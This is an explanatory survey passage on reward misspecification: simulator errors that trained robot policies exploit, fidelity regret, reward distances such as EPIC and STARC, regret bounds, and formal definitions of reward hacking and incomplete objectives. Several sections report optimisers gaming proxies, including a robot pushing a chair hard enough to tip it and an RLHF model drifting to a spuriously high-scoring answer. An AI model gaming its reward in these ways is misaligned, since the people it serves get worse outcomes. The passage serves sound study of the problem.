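### Policies that find the simulator's mistakes

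The lemma uses the largest error anywhere in the model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives a more exact account, which weights the error at each situation and action by how often the policy gets there, so errors in situations the robot never reaches have no effect. But training determines which situations the robot reaches, and it favours those where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

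In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), researchers rebuilt neural-network simulators of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from 10,000 rows of recorded walking. The simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately, but none of the recordings contained a fall. When the researchers trained walking policies in simulators built from a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall. Under real physics rules, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. Their simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the original developers' policy, so the simulators' accuracy on ordinary walking was little evidence that they would be accurate there.

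*Into My Arms* (2026) describes a similar problem on a physical machine. Researchers trained AIREC, a robot that moves people from a bed to a wheelchair, in a simulator where the wheelchair was fixed in place. Some policies learned to push against the chair to help place the person in it, hard enough to tip over a real wheelchair. Because the simulated chair could not move, pushing had no apparent downside. The researchers removed the behaviour by enlarging the chair's outline in the simulator, which kept the robot from touching the real chair.

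An incomplete model often only makes a robot perform worse. A cube-turning policy in *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026) reached its goal in 99.2% of simulated episodes but only 19 of 25 real ones, mainly because the real cube responded differently to the same movements. In four of the failures the robot ran out of time, and in two it pushed the cube out of the workspace. More worryingly, a policy may fail to react to safety mechanisms that its simulator lacked, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of mismatches between simulation and reality.

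### Measuring the loss exactly

Nobody can try every possible way of walking, so the full cost of trusting a simulator is usually unknown. Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, measured it for genetic circuits, in which genes inside a cell act as logic gates. Each design used three or four gates from a published library, few enough for a computer to score every combination. Fidelity regret is the loss from letting a cheap simulator choose:

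fidelity regret = best reference score of any design − reference score of the cheap simulator's top design

The reference score comes from a more detailed simulator. Flynn divides the result by the difference between the best and worst reference scores, so 0 means the design chosen using the less detailed simulator was the best one and 1 means it was the worst.

The paper arranges its simulators in levels of increasing detail. The lowest checks only that the circuit's wiring computes the right function, so it gives every valid design the same score. The second calculates the circuit's average output, and Flynn used it as the low-compute simulator. Higher levels model variation between single cells, the burden on the cell's growth, and the speed of response. Over 21,362 designs, Flynn made 72 comparisons between the low-compute simulator and a higher level. The mean regret was 0.369. Regret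 was at least 0.5 in 25 comparisons and zero in only 6.

The loss depended heavily on what the simplified simulator left out. For a yeast library, the mean regret was 0.113 on signal quality in single cells and 0.801 on growth burden. The simulator has no variable for the load a circuit puts on the cell, so it picks gates that slow the cell's growth. Across all the libraries, the median rank of its top design was the 55th percentile for growth burden, hardly better than a random design.

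Flynn also tested whether better optimisers lose more, using two Anthropic language models from late 2025. At the most intensive level of search, Claude Opus 4.5 found the design that the low-compute simulator scored highest in 86.4% of runs, against 60.0% for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus's regret was higher by 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.105, so the evidence for a difference is weak. Longer search had a clearer effect when the models received the simulator's scores and revised their designs, with regret rising from 0.602 after one round to 0.742 after five. Regret did not rise in this way with sampling more designs without that feedback and keeping the best.

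A control experiment shows that search was not harmful in itself. Flynn scored the same set of proposals against two references as the search intensified. Regret rose from 0.558 to 0.674 on growth burden but fell from 0.313 to 0.199 on a measure of signal separation, where the design the low-compute simulator ranked highest was the best one.

Part of the regret reflects a different objective rather than a less accurate prediction, because the higher levels score different properties of a circuit. The reference scores combine laboratory measurements of single gates, and nobody built the whole circuits to check them. The regret can also depend on how the gates are ordered. The worst case fell from 0.999 to 0.123 when Flynn allowed every order. Still, using just 34% of the budget to re-score the faster simulator's top designs with the reference left a mean excess regret of 0.016, compared with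 0.305 for relying on the faster simulator alone, though Flynn chose that percentage using the same data.

### Side effects the robot cannot see

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones and are missing from the robot's model. In their standard example, a robot must push a box across a room as fast as possible. Its model includes everything that affects the time taken, but not the effect of pushing a box over a rug, so the robot dirties the rug. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) argues that such gaps are inevitable in any model of a complex setting, whether people write it or a machine learns it.

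Giving a robot negative feedback does not necessarily reduce the harm it causes. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, simulated the box-pusher on a 15 × 15 grid. Its state description consisted of its two coordinates and whether it was pushing the box. Crossing the rug or knocking over a vase carried a penalty of 5 that was missing from the robot's model. In one version, a simulated person disapproved of certain actions and the robot stopped taking them. This worked no better than no feedback, because the robot could replace a forbidden action with another that was just as bad or worse. Results improved when the robot used the feedback to train a classifier that predicted which other actions would cause side effects.

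The classifier presumably worked because the rug didn't move, so coordinates were enough to locate it. If someone moved the rug, the robot would avoid the bare floor where it had been and drive over the rug in its new place. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that learning from feedback requires a state description detailed enough to represent the side effect.

People can also prevent side effects by changing the room. In the same simulations, watching at most five of the robot's trips was enough to choose a change that worked without altering the robot's route, such as putting a protective sheet over the rug. A sheet works even when the rug covers the whole floor. But someone has to notice the dirt first, and this research deliberately excludes side effects that threaten safety, for which waiting for the first accident would be unacceptable.

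Many people seem willing to tolerate minor side effects. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein analysed 180 survey responses about a household robot and 180 about self-driving cars. About 77% of the household-robot respondents would tolerate a floor-cleaning robot that sprayed water on the wall, and 57% of the self-driving-car respondents would tolerate a car that braked sharply at stop signs. In the terms used for the tray, these people would accept some regret from a machine that still brought them a net gain. They were judging descriptions, though, and might be less tolerant if they experienced the side effects themselves.

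Klassen and colleagues see some hope in models learned from large amounts of data, which may record far more than any one task requires. They describe a planning problem in which a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. Because the state description includes oil, a planner can find a route on which the truck cleans oil from a few squares, even though its goal is only to reach the factory. The example shows how a detailed description can help, but researchers wrote this one by hand, and learned models may not be as detailed. The planner also needs some way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones, such as a list of places the animals might want to reach.

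### Rewards written for a different world

Sometimes the robot's world model is right and the person's is wrong. People choose a reward by imagining what a robot would do with it, and the world they imagine may differ from the one the robot acts in. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) proves that this *expectation mismatch* can leave no reward that works in both worlds.

In one example, a robot can press one of two switches. The right switch leads to a safe end state and the left to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches. Any reward that looks correct to the supervisor must therefore make the robot press left, which takes it to the unsafe state. A reward that makes it press right would give the supervisor what they want, but they would reject it as a mistake.

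The formal version describes what a person wants as a set of expectations about how often the robot visits certain states. The expected frequency is zero for a forbidden state and above zero for a goal. A reward satisfies the person if every policy they think it could produce would meet those expectations in their own model. The reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the robot's model breaks an expectation in that model. For some pairs of human and robot models, every reward that satisfies the person is misspecified.

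Mechergui and Sreedharan's conclusion that it no longer makes sense to speak of a true reward seems too strong. The switch example works because the reward is for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state, the robot would press right, and the same reward would suit both models. The example therefore doesn't rule out a true reward that scores outcomes. The practical problem remains, because people often build their ideas about how to do a task into the rewards they write. They also leave out states they think the robot can't reach, such as the top of a table.

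Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the idea in five kinds of grid world, giving the simulated person slightly wrong beliefs, such as not knowing about a moving walkway. They compared their method with a simplified form of inverse reward design, which treats the reward someone wrote as a clue to the one they meant. The simplified method broke an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations, depending on the grid. Their method works out which states the person might want visited or avoided, and asks about them when it cannot find a plan that fits every possibility. It asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions per problem and, by design, broke no expectations. The test conditions were favorable, however, because the answers were always correct, the robot's own model was accurate, and the robot knew exactly what the person believed about the world.

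## Measuring the gap and bounding the loss it can cause

A wrong weight on damage is an error in one number, but most reward functions assign a number to every step a robot might take. Measuring a proxy's error therefore means comparing the whole function with the true one. The L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at every step, is a poor guide to how the robot will behave.

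Multiplying any reward R by 10 multiplies every policy's total by 10, so the ranking of policies stays the same, yet the distance between R and 10R is nine times the size of R. As Skalse and Abate objected, the distance can also be tiny between rewards that rank all policies in opposite order, such as 0.001R and −0.001R. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) use these two cases to argue for a different kind of measure.

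Many researchers avoid the problem by training a policy on the proxy and checking how much true reward it earns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method. It requires a full training run, and a bad result could come from either the proxy or the training. A good result can also be misleading. Suppose people rank three places A, B, C from best to worst, and the proxy ranks them A, C, B. The robot goes to A and passes the test. If A later closes, the robot goes to C, the place people like least.

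### Changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

A useful distance between rewards should stay the same when a reward is changed in a way that doesn't affect how it ranks policies, such as multiplying it by a positive number.

*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path the additions cancel:

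(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Only the starting situation is left, and the robot doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy's total moves by the same amount. Designers use shaping to give a robot hints on the way to a distant goal. Adding a constant *c* to every step is a special case, with Φ equal to −*c*/(1 − γ) everywhere. (A constant can matter in a task that ends on arrival, as it did in learning from comparisons, but here the steps go on forever.)

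The remaining change, *redistribution over successor states*, is possible only when an action can have more than one result. Suppose a robot tosses parcels onto a shelf and half of them land upright. A reward of 10 for an upright parcel and 0 for a fallen one averages 5 per toss. A reward of 5 for either result has the same average, as does a reward of 0 for upright and 10 for fallen. The robot controls only whether it tosses, so all three rewards rank its policies identically. On a better shelf, where 80% land upright, the averages would be 8, 5 and 2, and the rewards would no longer be equivalent.

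Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

### Canonicalise, normalise, compare

The distances EPIC, DARD and STARC compare two rewards in the same way. They first *canonicalise* each reward, which means replacing it with a standard representative of the rewards that differ from it only by harmless additions. They then divide each result by its size to remove scale, and compare the two.

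A two-room problem can be worked by hand. A robot is in the hall or the kitchen, and at each step it stays or switches rooms. People want it in the kitchen, so the true reward is 2 for every step that ends there. The discount factor is 0.5. One proxy gives 4 for entering the kitchen and −4 for leaving it. Another gives 2 for entering the kitchen and 0 for every other step.

| Step | True reward | Entry-and-exit proxy | Entry-only proxy | True, canonical | Entry-and-exit, canonical | Entry-only, canonical |
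|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Hall to kitchen | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Stay in kitchen | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.25 |

By L2 distance the entry-only proxy looks better, at 2 from the true reward against 4.9 for the other.

The canonical columns come from a method that Skalse and colleagues call value-adjusted levelling. Pick any fixed policy, here one that moves at random, and let V(s) be its expected total from situation s. Then

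canonical reward = average over next situations of [R + γV(s′)] − V(s)

which is how much better a step is than the random policy's average from the same room. Under the true reward the random policy averages 1 per step, so V is 2 in both rooms, and entering the kitchen comes to 2 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 1. Under the entry-and-exit proxy V is 2 in the hall and −2 in the kitchen, and entering comes to 4 + 0.5 × (−2) − 2, which is again 1. The other rows match as well, because that proxy is the true reward plus shaping, with a potential of 4 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall.

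Dividing each canonical column by its length and taking the L2 distance gives 0 for the entry-and-exit proxy and about 1.05 for the entry-only one. On this scale, opposite rewards are 2 apart and unrelated ones about 1.41. The entry-only proxy's bad score is justified, because a robot that optimises it walks in and out of the kitchen forever and, starting from the hall, collects a true total of 2.67 out of a possible 4.

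EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced, canonicalises with a different formula:

canonical reward = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random, independently of one another. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1. In the two-room problem, EPIC produces the same canonical columns because both rooms can be reached from each room. The distance for the entry-only proxy is 0.53.

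In a larger building, independent draws of S and S′ include steps no robot could take. Gleave and colleagues allow this on purpose, since a step that is impossible in training may become possible somewhere else. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) argues that this works badly when the reward is a neural network. The network's training didn't include a home robot teleporting across a room, so its output for that step is close to arbitrary, but EPIC still includes that output in its result. The paper's own distance, DARD, draws next situations from a model of the environment, which keeps nearly all the steps physically plausible. For learned rewards in two simulated settings, multi-agent navigation and a robotic arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies much better than the baseline methods did.

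EPIC and DARD remove shaping and scale but not redistribution. STARC removes all three because it averages over the next situations that the environment produces. This requires only the ability to sample transitions, not their explicit probabilities.

### What the distances guarantee

Write J(π) for the true expected total of a policy π, and d for the STARC distance between the true reward and the proxy. Suppose training moves the robot from π₁ to some π₂ that scores at least as high on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that

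J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (best J − worst J) × d

for some constant U, and that for at least one such pair of policies

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L × (best J − worst J) × d

for some positive constant L. Both constants depend on the environment and on the version of STARC, but not on the rewards. The upper bound covers any two policies, so it applies to a robot whose training stops halfway as well as to one that optimises perfectly. Together the bounds make a small distance both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

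The reason is geometric. We can describe each policy by how often it takes each step, with later steps discounted. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space, and the policy's total reward is a linear function of that point. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space, and the worst disagreement between two reward functions grows with the angle between their directions.

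The theorems prove that U and L exist, but they don't guarantee that these constants are close to 1 or to each other. A designer who measures a distance of 0.1 therefore can't infer the regret from that distance.

EPIC has an upper bound of its own. Gleave and colleagues show that

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance)/(1 − γ)

where the size is a root mean square and K measures how badly the test data cover what the optimised policies do. If an optimal policy takes some step four times as often as the step appears in the data, K is at least 4. That is the figure for the two-room problem with all four steps equally common, and the bound comes to about 95, in a problem where no policy earns more than 4 and the actual regret is 1.33.

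Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC nonetheless has no upper bound of STARC's kind. For example, a small reward and its negative rank policies in opposite orders. Adding the same large reward to both for a step that can't happen in the environment doesn't change any policy's total. But after normalisation the large shared part dominates, so the EPIC distance between the two opposite rewards can be made arbitrarily small. EPIC's own bound still holds, because it is proportional to the size of the reward, which includes the large number on the impossible step. STARC's bound compares the loss with the range between the best and worst policies. That seems the right comparison, since a loss of 0.01 is the worst possible result if the best and worst policies differ by only 0.01.

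EPIC gives no lower bound on regret either. One reward function might give 1 if a certain action leads to one place and 0.1 if it leads to another, while a second swaps the two numbers. Both reward only that action, so they rank policies the same way in every environment, yet the EPIC distance between them is positive. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can bound regret from below in all environments at once, because every policy does equally well where the robot's actions have no effect. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment. A designer whose robot will be moved to unknown buildings might reasonably give up that bound to use EPIC, which doesn't depend on the environment.

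DARD came without a regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues show that it too can separate rewards that differ only on impossible steps.

They also compared how well 223 measures tracked the regret of the optimal policies, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 situations and four actions.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
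| STARC with L2 lengths | 0.856 |
| STARC with L1 lengths (sums of absolute values) | 0.873 |

The choice of length matters a good deal. One poor pairing cut the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052. Because these rewards were random tables rather than neural networks, the experiment could not show the advantage DARD was designed to have.

STARC distances are harder to measure in larger problems. In a simulated reaching task with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate them by sampling. Their estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90, although the real distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, so the estimates can rank candidate rewards, but a designer who saw only the 0.90 could not tell that the proxy was perfect.

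All of this requires a true reward to compare against, and nobody has one outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models with one another and trusting the larger clusters, because several methods arrived at a similar answer. That works if the methods make different mistakes. But models trained on data from the same people, with the same wrong assumption about how people choose, could form a large cluster around the wrong reward.

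### A guarantee from the largest error

There is a simpler bound with no unspecified constants, for a designer who can limit the proxy's error on every step. Suppose the proxy is never off by more than ε. By the same sum as for reward errors in the simulation lemma, any policy's true and proxy totals then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Let π\* be the policy with the highest true total and π̂ the one with the highest proxy total. Then

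true total of π\* ≤ proxy total of π\* + ε/(1 − γ)
≤ proxy total of π̂ + ε/(1 − γ)
≤ true total of π̂ + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The middle line holds because π̂ scores highest on the proxy. So

regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

Skalse and colleagues prove both results while deriving their upper bound. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to 100, and the regret is at most 2. For a transition error of the same size, the limit was 99.5.

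The limit can't be improved in general. Suppose one policy truly earns 0.51 per step and another earns 0.49. A proxy that gives both 0.50 is never wrong by more than 0.01, but if the robot breaks the tie by choosing the worse policy, it loses 0.02 per step, or 2 in all.

For a single choice, the regret is at most 2ε. With a weight of 1 on damage, the tray robot scores its three routes at −10, −7 and −6, when their true utilities are −10, −11 and −22. Its largest error is 16, so the bound is 32, and its regret is 12. With a weight of 50, the largest error is 180 and the bound is 360, but the robot takes the best route, so its regret is zero.

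An exact account explains the slack:

regret = (overrating of the chosen option) − (overrating of the best option) − (the chosen option's lead on the proxy)

With a weight of 1, the robot overrates route C by 16, rates route A correctly and scores C 4 higher than A, so the loss is 16 − 0 − 4 = 12. Raising every score equally therefore causes no loss, and 2ε can be replaced by the difference between the largest and smallest gap, here 16. Underrating an option is also harmless unless it is the best one, which is why a weight of 50 causes no loss.

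### Why a small average error guarantees so little

Designers rarely know the largest error. What they usually have is an average over a sample, and that is much weaker evidence.

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 plans and is exactly right about 999 of them, whose true values run from 0 to 10. It gives the last plan a score of 15 when its true value is −85, an error of 100. The average error is then 100/1,000 = 0.1, which makes the model look very accurate. But a robot that picks the highest-scoring plan will take the bad one every time, for a regret of 95, whereas one that picked at random would take it once in a thousand times. Testing the model on 100 plans drawn at random would miss the problem nine times out of ten.

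An error of the same size in the other direction would hardly matter. If the model scored the best plan at −90, the average error would again be 0.1, but the robot would take the second-best plan, which is probably worth nearly as much.

An average error does imply some limit on the worst case. With 1,000 equally weighted plans and an average error of 0.1, no single error can exceed 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. The factor of 1,000 corresponds to K in EPIC's bound, since both measure how far an optimiser can concentrate on something rare in the data. With only a handful of routes, the factor is small enough for the limit to be useful, but a language model can write so many different answers that the limit is too large to be of any use.

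### Testing on one distribution, optimising towards another

Most tests of reward models use ordinary outputs, but optimisation pushes a robot towards whatever scores highest. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, illustrates the problem with a language model that has three possible answers to a prompt. The reward model's score is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that the raters' comparisons happened to favour.

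| Answer | How often the original model gives it | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward model's scores have a correlation of about 0.88 with true acceptability on the original model's answers. The correlation is high because nearly all of those answers are answers 1 and 2, which the reward model ranks correctly, but it gives answer 3 the highest score.

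RLHF, in the form Gans analyses, maximises the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the original model. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales. As λ shrinks, average acceptability first rises from 0.743, reaching about 0.86 at λ = 0.05, so the reward model is useful up to a point. As λ shrinks further, the model comes to give answer 3 every time, and average acceptability falls to 0.4. Gans chose the numbers to produce this result, so the example shows only that a reward can pass a reasonable test and still lead to worse answers when a model is optimised for it.

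Gleave and colleagues found a failure that nobody had designed. In a simulated maze, they learned two rewards using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together. The policies trained alongside these rewards had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. The researchers attribute the drop to the rewards being reasonable on the steps the original policies took but poor on the different steps a new policy tried.

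Gleave and colleagues also built a reward, called Mirage, to score misleadingly well on their own measure, EPIC distance. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. On data from random movement, its distance from the true reward was 0.017, about a quarter of the distance for a reward learned from preferences. Yet training on the preference-based reward produced a near-optimal policy, while training on Mirage produced one with a return of −30.4. On data from an expert, Mirage's distance fell to 0.00005, since an expert has no reason to go near the false goal. The distance was large, at 0.397, only on data from a mixture of expert and random movement, which often got round the wall and then strayed. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend testing on a broad range of plausible steps. That is good advice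 for a maze, but they knew where the false goal was, and a designer with a real reward model would not have that knowledge.

### Proxies that no optimiser could exploit

One way round the problem would be a proxy so well behaved that raising its score can never lower the true reward, wherever the optimiser goes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy *unhackable*. A pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

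J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and unhackable otherwise. Ties are allowed, so a proxy may treat two policies as equal when one is truly better.

Their example is a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms, the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. It misses the value of a clean kitchen, but it never ranks a worse selection above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value between rooms also depends on the true values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, truly worth 2.5,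 above the kitchen alone.

The proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom was a safe simplification, but it becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic every day, for a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. Another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten, for a proxy score of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though the second has the higher true value.

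Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that may randomise, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the same geometry as STARC. Two linear functions that point in even slightly different directions will rank some pair of points differently in any region with volume, however small. The result therefore still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. A proxy that doesn't give every policy the same score is hackable whenever its STARC distance from the true reward is above zero.

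If the robot has only finitely many policies to choose from, there is always a proxy that is unhackable without being a perfect copy of the true reward. But that proxy may not be a simplification, which would merge some policies the true reward ranks differently, by giving them equal value, and keep the rest of the ranking. In a problem with two situations, two actions and four deterministic policies, the researchers found that each possible ranking allows exactly two of the six pairs of policies to be merged. Merging any other pair gives all four policies the same value.

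Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised. They recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy that people then check before using it. The recommendation is sensible, but a hackable reward can still be safe to optimise. The tray robot with a weight of 50 on damage has a hackable proxy, because it prefers a gamble with an 85% chance of route A and a 15% chance of route C to the certainty of B, when B is truly better. Yet it causes no harm, because A on its own beats both options and the robot never has to choose between them. The researchers acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking and that their definition is arguably too strict, mainly because it counts both directions of disagreement equally. A policy with a low proxy score and a high true value makes a proxy hackable, but an optimiser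 is unlikely to find such a policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackability more loosely. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires the proxy and the true reward to be correlated under that policy, as average speed and commute time are in traffic. The proxy is hackable if the policy that optimises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the 2022 one. Gans's reward model is hackable under both, because optimisation lowers acceptability from 0.743 to 0.4. The entry-only proxy in the two-room problem is hackable under the 2022 definition, but not under the looser one if the base policy moves at random, because walking in and out of the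 kitchen earns 2.67 and random movement earns 2.

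## Preferences left out of the objective altogether

Omitting a preference is a separate kind of gap from giving it the wrong weight, because the objective then puts no limit on how badly the robot can violate it. The tray robot gave damage the wrong weight, but even a weight of 0.01 would keep it from causing more than 100 units of damage to save a minute. If its designers had left damage out of the objective, the weight would be zero, and the robot would accept any amount of damage to save a second.

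### Why objectives have holes in them

Economists study a similar problem in contracts. A *complete contract* would specify what a worker receives for every action in every circumstance, and nobody can write one. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. The people writing a contract or a reward can't think of everything, and thinking harder costs money. Contracts leave out things that matter but that no court could verify, much as reward functions leave out things that designers don't know how to turn into a reward. Sometimes the writers omit something on purpose and plan to add it once they know more. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need a correct reward for every possible answer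 to every possible prompt.

In a 1991 paper that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that paying people for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better even though scores are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to the evaluation of AI systems. The parallel isn't perfect, since a teacher has interests of their own and a robot starts with only those its designers gave it. But once those differ from what people want, the robot can gain by making people worse off, as a worker can in a badly designed job.

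### A recommender that sees two attributes out of four

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A state of the world has *L* attributes, each with a minimum value, and people's utility *U* rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if *C*(state) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute. Once the robot has used all the available resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The designers can include only *J* < *L* of the attributes in the proxy, and the robot moves through feasible states until it maximizes the proxy. The proxy correctly treats more of each included attribute as better, and its only fault is that it omits the rest.

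Their example is a system that ranks posts. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four may total at most 100, a cap that represents limited user attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6).

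| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74, 3.74, 6, 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

On this path the robot first uses up the slack, which harms nobody. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being, and at first this also raises true utility, because those two are plentiful and the others are scarce. True utility reaches its highest possible value at (5, 5, 5, 5), but the proxy keeps rising beyond that state. By (7, 7, 1, 1) true utility has fallen back to its starting value. The last stretch adds 0.14 to the proxy and takes 1.86 from true utility, which ends 1.86 below its starting value and 5.86 below its maximum (the regret). True utility follows the same pattern in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation for every pair of attributes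 they put in the proxy.

The damage depends on how many attributes the designers left out. With three attributes in the proxy, the robot would finish with 5.77 of each and none of the fourth. Its utility would be 17.3, which is worse than 20 but still better than at the starting point.

### How large the loss can get

Theorem 1 covers any continuous proxy that omits at least one attribute and rises with each one it includes. If the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

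A state with some attributes at their floors may still be good, but Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. It concerns the set of states that satisfy *C* and are worth at least *u*, where *u* is any level of utility, however low. If this set is *compact*, which here means closed and bounded, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches states that are either impossible or worth less than *u*. If the set is compact for every *u*, any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to any given *u* or below, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the set is not compact for some *u*, at least one incomplete proxy can keep improving without this happening.

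Diminishing returns are the usual reason for compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical conditions, compactness holds if the utility added by each further unit of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), gives a case where compactness fails. Two attributes are limited by *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and utility is *x* + 2*y*. Giving up a unit of *x* for a unit of *y* always raises utility, so a robot that maximises *y* alone does exactly what people want.

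Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as an instance of Theorem 2, but its loss has a limit. Resource use depends on the square of well-being, so pushing well-being from 0 to −5 would use up resources instead of freeing them, and the robot gains nothing by doing it. Another of Neth's examples illustrates the theorem better. Utility is *x* + *y* and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so lowering *y* always frees some resources, though in ever smaller amounts. The table gives the final state for proxies of the form *x* + (weight × *y*), with floors far below Neth's floor of zero.

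| Weight on *y* | Floor of *y* | Final *x* | Final *y* | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | −100 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.1 | −100 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.01 | −100 | 4.31 | −2.34 | 1.97 |
| 0 | −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
| 0 | −100 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

A robot that gives a preference one hundredth of the correct weight stops at −2.34, but a robot that gives it no weight goes on to −100, gaining less than 0.02 of extra *x*.

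A proxy that gives positive weight to every attribute can still lead to a bad result. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade them off wrongly. They prove that when the feasible states are bounded, a strong enough optimiser can end up at any state on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where raising one attribute means lowering another, depending on the proxy. In their example, a restaurant agent has accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction and values both, but some proxies of this kind lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely. In the recommender example, the worst state on the frontier has 10 of one attribute and none of the rest, so it is worth 10, less than the 14.14 that came from ignoring two attributes.

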